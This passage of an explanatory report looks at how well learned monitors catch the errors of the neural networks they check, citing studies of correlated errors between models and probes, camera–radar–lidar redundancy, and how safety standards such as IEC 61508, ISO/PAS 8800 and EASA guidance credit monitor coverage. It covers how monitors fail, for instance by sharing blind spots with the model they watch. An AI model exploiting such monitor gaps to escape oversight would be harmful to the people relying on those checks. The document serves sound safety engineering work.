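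They call it a false agreement when both models, or both probes, accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

P(false agreement) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' answers so that the models accepted claims as often as the probes did. With one type of probe, false agreements then fell from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%. Almost all the improvement was in the first term, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the second fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes were more accurate than the answers, but their errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors.

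On average, the second probe exposed 39% to 43% of the better probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. If the two probes' errors had been independent, it would have exposed about three-quarters of them at the same error rates. This is one of the most direct measurements of what a second model adds. A monitor that checks another model's own output, instead of a fixed list of claims, might do worse.

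During operation there are no labels to expose false agreements, but contradictions can reveal some of them. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and this can be detected without knowing the correct answer. The check found 30% to 78% of the false agreements between models' answers, depending on the dataset. It can't find an error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because that looks the same as two correct answers.

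They also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both probes accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. On familiar data, a probe trained only to recognise true claims did better, at 0.90, so the models' shared errors were easier to find with a more accurate probe than with one designed to look for them.

### Camera, radar and lidar

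In a car, the monitor can use a different kind of sensor from the model it checks. Low sun that blinds a camera doesn't affect radar, so a camera network and a radar monitor should fail together less often than two camera networks. But some conditions affect several sensors. A parked van can hide a child from both the camera and the lidar, and a pedestrian in very dark clothing is hard to see on camera at night and may reflect little light back to a lidar.

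A manufacturer that calls its camera and radar channels independent is claiming that the radar detects pedestrians the camera misses as reliably as it detects pedestrians overall. If the radar misses 1% of all pedestrians, it should also miss about 1% of those the camera misses, or about five in 500. If it misses 50 of those 500, its coverage of camera misses is 90%, not the 99% that its overall miss rate suggests.

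The engineers also need a reliable way to find the 500 camera misses. If they look only for scenes where the radar detected someone and the camera didn't, they will never find a pedestrian whom both missed, and the radar will appear to have perfect coverage. People would have to label the recordings, or the engineers would need a third sensor as a reference, preferably one that does not fail in the same conditions.

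Giving the monitor its own sensor does not guarantee high coverage either. Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor failed to prevent many crashes, even though the driving network did not use the lidar. Some of these failures may not have been due to the sensor, for instance if the car could no longer stop in time.

### What reduces shared failure

Running the same model again changes very little. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models on following a path through an image and reporting the colours along it, running each model three times on the same images. Between runs of the same model, κ ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, and when two runs both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence of eight colours in 42% to 74% of cases.

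Researchers have tried several ways of making two channels more different. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had language models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents that one model had written, then compared having that model review them twice with having it and a different model review them once each. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined ResNet-50 with ALIGN, an image model trained on different data and by a different method.

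| What differed | What the researchers measured | Similar pair or single model | More different pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family, first type of probe | False claims that both accept | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Model family, second type of probe | False claims that both accept | 8.4% | 8.9% |
| Formal language, first set of tasks | Same error when both specifications are wrong | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| Formal language, second set of tasks | Same error when both specifications are wrong | 10.1% | 5.7% |
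| Second reviewer | Planted errors found | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| Training data and method | Image classification accuracy | 76.5% (ResNet-50 alone) | 83.4% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with the first type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the second. It barely changed the number of false agreements, partly because two of the five families contained only one model each. Those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs, so their extra errors offset the lower correlation. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, far more variation than the choice of family explains, so engineers would learn more from testing the pair they intend to use than from checking whether its models share a family.

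The second reviewer's contribution is hard to interpret. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker outside model did no better than a fresh review by the original model. Song also could not verify some of the records of the original model's reviews.

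Training models on different data is the best-supported way to reduce the errors they share. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 image models, mostly of similar accuracy so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result. Errors overlapped most between copies of one network that started from different random weights. The overlap was smaller with different training settings, smaller still with a different architecture and then a different training method, and smallest with a different dataset. Adding ALIGN to ResNet-50 raised accuracy by almost seven percentage points, even though ALIGN alone was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50, at 75.5%. Each model also tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right, which made it easier to choose between their answers.

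A monitor based on a physical rule performs a different task from the network, as well as using a different source of information. For example, a monitor that compares the distance to an obstacle with the braking distance doesn't need to classify the obstacle, so it cannot mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist as a network can. It can still fail at the same time as the network if its sensor also misses the obstacle.

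### Monitors that catch what the model misses

Some models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of whether work by AI agents met a list of requirements. Their sets of errors overlapped by 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. The paper attributes this to the models' different standards. For example, GPT-5.4 was strict about programming and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

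If overlap means shared errors as a proportion of all errors made by either model, and the models are about equally accurate, a second model would be right on about 72% of the first one's errors in research and 66% in programming. This is much better than the 39% to 43% in Gorbett and colleagues' test, but it does not necessarily mean the models' errors are independent. Two independent models that were each wrong on 28% of items would overlap by about 16%, while two that were each wrong on 10% would overlap by only about 5%. An overlap of 16% could therefore be what chance predicts or about three times as much.

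Monitors for image networks can also catch errors that don't show in the network's own signals. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor used a separate vision model to catch more than half of the network's misses. In the runway experiment, a monitor based on simple image statistics detected the noise that made the feature monitor fail, although both used the same camera image. A monitor that processes the image differently can therefore sometimes work despite a shared sensor.

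Separate information helps a monitor only if it is related to the network's errors. Dario and colleagues' domain monitor used the aircraft's position and angles, which image noise cannot affect. But its alarms were almost unrelated to the network's errors, so it did little better than random rejection. When the network fails, engineers want the monitor to remain as able to detect errors as before and to raise alarms much more often.

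## What safety standards let a monitor count for

Credit is the amount by which a monitor may lower the integrity required of the network it monitors. Suppose a car may have at most one undetected dangerous failure in a million hours. Without credit, the camera network has to meet that limit by itself. If the assessor accepts that the monitor has 90% coverage, the network may fail dangerously ten times as often, and with 99% coverage, a hundred times as often.

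Designers have long been able to claim this kind of credit for hardware diagnostics, under much more definite rules than those for neural networks. IEC 61508 limits the safety integrity level (SIL) that a part can support according to its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are either safe or detected. According to Analog Devices' *Diagnostics on your Diagnostics*, raising this share from 60% to 99% takes a part without redundancy from no safety claim to SIL 3. Each level represents a tenfold reduction in risk, so better diagnostics can account for a thousandfold difference, although the designer must also meet the standard's other requirements.

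### The third edition of IEC 61508

The current edition dates from 2010. IEC registered the final text of the new Part 2, which covers hardware and whole systems, in May 2026. The final vote closed on 13 November, when IEC still listed the text as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the third edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

Part 2 gains requirements on diagnostic functions and an annex on common-cause failures. In IEC's 2025 draft, the annex covers how such failures spread through a system and lists possible initiating causes, though the list may not be complete. Engineers who apply the annex to a network and its monitor would have to consider shared training images and labels as well as shared power supplies. The coverage calculation still applies only to hardware.

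The new edition also sorts AI software into three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I software with existing functional safety standards, but can do so only partly for class II and not at all for class III. A small network that engineers can test on every allowed input might be class I. The camera network is more likely to be class II or III, because it has no complete specification.

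IEC's draft of Part 1 applies to class I software, and to class II only in combination with a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III, although safety integrity levels (SILs) can still apply to the hardware that runs it. A carmaker could therefore run a class III network on a SIL 3 chip, but the network itself would have no SIL. The draft of Part 3, on software, mentions classes II and III in its scope but leaves unclear whether the requirements apply to them.

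TS 22440 was unfinished in spring 2026. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April. The first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions around AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. If the third edition of IEC 61508 comes out first, it will refer engineers with class II software to requirements that are not yet final.

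### AI used as a diagnostic

Until then, the closest general guidance is TR 5469, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2024) that explains risks and methods but sets no requirements. It assigns AI a usage level based on what the AI does in the system. The levels below come from the report's final draft, with examples for a car added.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and can make decisions about its function | A network that decides when to apply the emergency brakes |
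| A2 | In the safety system, but cannot make such decisions | A learned check on the emergency braking system's sensors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development | A tool that labels training images |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A driving network whose mistakes determine how often the emergency brakes have to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A voice assistant on a separate computer |

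ISO/IEC give diagnostics as their example of level A2, but add that the assessment can change depending on whether the diagnostic is critical to safety or only one of many minor contributors. A learned monitor that applies the brakes by itself arguably belongs in A1, since its alarm determines what the car does.

Level C includes AI that clearly reduces risk further but whose failure is not critical to keeping risk acceptable. The same monitor can therefore be at level A2 or C depending on the safety argument. The monitor's failure is critical if the argument depends on it catching 90% of the network's failures, but it may be at level C if the car would be acceptably safe without it. Even then, engineers would have to limit its false alarms.

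*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (October 2026) describes one way to avoid the question of credit. An AI system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation, while a conventional emergency shutdown system works independently. The designers classify the AI as level D and conclude that it needs no backup because it is not part of the safety function. Level C might be more accurate if operators act on the predictions, since their actions could change how often the shutdown system has to intervene.

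### Conventional safety functions around AI

TR 5469 also covers AI-controlled equipment protected by a conventional safety function. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises the architectures in an earlier draft of the report. One, essentially a Simplex architecture, has a detection mechanism that switches to a non-AI backup when conditions become unsafe. The backup may be as simple as doing nothing. Another has a supervisor that confines the AI to a safe set of actions, like the shield that reduces a steering command. If engineers know neither a suitable backup nor suitable limits, they have to combine the outputs of several learned models, for instance by voting.

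Egawa and Mariani list several kinds of diversity meant to make the redundant models fail together less often. Engineers can use different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware or AI technologies, or formulate the problem differently for each model. The summary doesn't rank these options or specify how much credit each one should get, although the evidence is strongest for using different training data.

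### Road vehicles

Carmakers use ISO 26262 for faults, such as a flipped bit that makes a camera's neural network miss a pedestrian. They use ISO 21448 for systems that work as built but not well enough, such as a network that misses the pedestrian because it was trained on too few images taken at dusk. It covers functions whose safety depends on awareness of the surroundings.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It also covers AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. A learned monitor needs both kinds of analysis, because a high detection rate for bit flips is no evidence that it detects the mistakes a network makes when it has no fault.

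ISO/PAS 8800 explicitly covers AI used as a safety mechanism. But ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements for achieving acceptable risk, because the uses of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so fast. The document instead explains how to build a safety argument for each project, including the role of numerical targets and what to do after retraining. A carmaker can presumably use such an argument to claim numerical credit for a monitor, but will have to justify the figure from scratch.

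### Aviation

Aircraft developers assign each function a development assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) describes how developers can take credit for a backup under ARP4754A, an industry guideline. For a function that requires level A, they can develop the main system to level A and a sufficiently independent backup to level C. If the main system uses machine learning, the paper suggests developing it to level C and the backup to level A.

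This would lower the demands on the network by two levels, but only if the backup takes over when it should. In the design the paper discusses, the main system has to detect its own failure and hand over control. According to the paper, there is only limited evidence that learned perception systems can do this. A separate monitor could make the switch instead, but the reduction would then depend on that monitor's coverage.

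The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more restrictive about learned components. In its *Concept Paper*, the agency says it will initially accept machine learning only below the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems. It also rules out lowering the level of any item within a machine learning component, so a learned monitor in the same component as the network could not reduce the level the network must meet. EASA plans to revisit these limits as experience grows.

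The same guidance also allows for test data. Aviation engineers traditionally rely on strict development methods to keep software errors rare, and do not calculate how reliable the software is. For machine learning, EASA asks for metrics from which applicants can estimate the probability of each relevant failure mode. Applicants also have to analyse what happens when inputs fall outside the operating domain. Monitors that contribute to the safety case may use uncertainty estimates, but the guidance gives no fixed rule for converting a measured detection rate into a lower assurance level.

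These rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to specific areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish joint guidelines for machine learning in aircraft in June 2026.

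### The case for numerical credit

Under a policy of numerical credit, an assessor would accept a coverage figure measured on test data for a learned monitor and allow the network to fail correspondingly more often. The main argument for this policy is that engineers can measure coverage. A fixed network and a fixed monitor have a definite rate of undetected failures under given conditions, and Kläs and colleagues have shown how to include such a rate in a calculation of total risk. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (September 2026) similarly suggests using measures such as an AI agent's rate of unsafe actions as evidence in a functional safety analysis. That rate describes how often the agent fails, so an engineer would still need to know how many of those failures a monitor catches.

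Supporters can also point out that conventional verification does not guarantee high coverage. Terrosi and colleagues' lidar monitor used no machine learning, yet it failed to prevent many crashes. Engineers can verify that such a monitor follows its rule, but they have to test it to find out how many failures the rule catches. And if standards give learned monitors no credit, carmakers have less reason to pay for good ones.

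Michael Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects opinion on using AI in safety functions to shift. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he writes that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but that people might in future have to explain why they left out an AI that would have prevented an accident.

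Evidence for numerical credit would have to come from the exact versions of the network and monitor that will run in the car. Engineers would need a representative sample of dangerous failures, an independent way to find those the monitor missed, and a count of the alarms that came in time. A cautious assessor would use the lower end of the statistical range, limit the false alarm rate, and withdraw the credit after retraining until engineers repeated the test.

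### The case for treating learned monitors as a bonus

A stricter policy gives credit only to monitors that engineers have verified by conventional methods. A car may still have a learned monitor, but it must be safe enough without one. The argument is that a coverage figure describes one mix of failures, which can change with the weather or the next version of the network. ISO/IEC warn that continuously improving a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Training data can also cause a network and its monitor to fail on the same inputs, which a test set from the same source may not reveal.

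The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that calling a system "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding possible or necessary (quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*).

Supporters of the strict policy would accept a written rule, code verified to the required level, and an analysis of the causes of failure that the monitor shares with the network. They would also need evidence that the backup can reach a safe state and that the sensors reflect the real situation. They could use test data from a learned monitor to show that it does not interfere with the safety function, but not to lower the requirements on the network.

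Kindermann reports that some engineers would regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 only lightly, but thinks it is still worth asking developers of such systems about their requirements, version control and proof that the concept works.

### How much credit test data can support

Suppose the camera network fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the limit for undetected failures is one in a million hours. The monitor then needs 99.9% coverage. To support that figure with 95% confidence, it would have to catch about 3,000 failures without a miss, which would take around three million hours of driving. Supporting a figure of 90% would take only 29 failures without a miss, or about 29,000 hours, but a monitor with that coverage would still leave one undetected failure in every 10,000 hours.

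A credit of perhaps a factor of ten therefore seems defensible for a learned monitor if engineers repeat the test after every change. Most projects can't justify a factor of a thousand. Engineers also can't reach that figure by multiplying the learned monitor's credit by a separate credit for a radar monitor, because the two monitors may fail together.

The strict policy avoids the need for these statistics only if the monitor's sensors are good enough. Otherwise, engineers still need test data to find out how often a verified braking rule misses a pedestrian. The policy works best for simple properties such as speed.

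### Who checks the monitor

A monitor can also fail. Under IEC 61508, a failed diagnostic is not in itself a dangerous failure, because the safety function it checks still works. However, as Analog Devices explains, every dangerous failure then goes undetected. If the diagnostic normally catches 99% of dangerous failures, the rate of undetected failures rises a hundredfold without anyone noticing.

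How much this matters depends on how long the monitor stays broken. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of failures while it works, but stops working without warning once every 10,000 hours of driving on average. If the car drives for an hour a day and a mechanic tests the monitor every two years, it will be broken for about 3.6% of the driving time. Its average coverage is then about 95.5%, and about four and a half times as many failures go undetected as if the monitor always worked.

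The standards differ in what they require of the diagnostics themselves. According to Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 requires manufacturers to state the failure rate of their diagnostics but gives little guidance on how well they must build them. IEC 62061, a machinery standard, is clearer, requiring diagnostics either to be as reliable and as carefully developed as the safety function or to be tested every two years. ISO 26262 has a metric for latent faults, which stay hidden until another fault occurs. Analog Devices hopes the third edition of IEC 61508 will bring such rules together.

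A car could test its monitor at every start, rather than every two years, by giving it a stored image that should trigger an alarm. This would reveal a dead processor or a disconnected cable within a day. It would miss gaps left by training, because a monitor that fails to detect errors involving pedestrians in winter coats would still raise the correct alarm for the stored image.

Finding blind spots requires new labelled failures. EASA calls for continuous safety assessment based on operational data and incidents, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes collecting field data. But if the network and the monitor both miss a pedestrian and no accident follows, the car's log contains nothing unusual, so engineers still have to check a sample of ordinary recordings.

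The new Part 1 of IEC 61508 adds requirements on the levels of independence of the people who carry out functional safety assurance activities. For a learned monitor, the assessors would also need test images that its developers did not choose, because a gap in the developers' images would hide the same failures from both groups.
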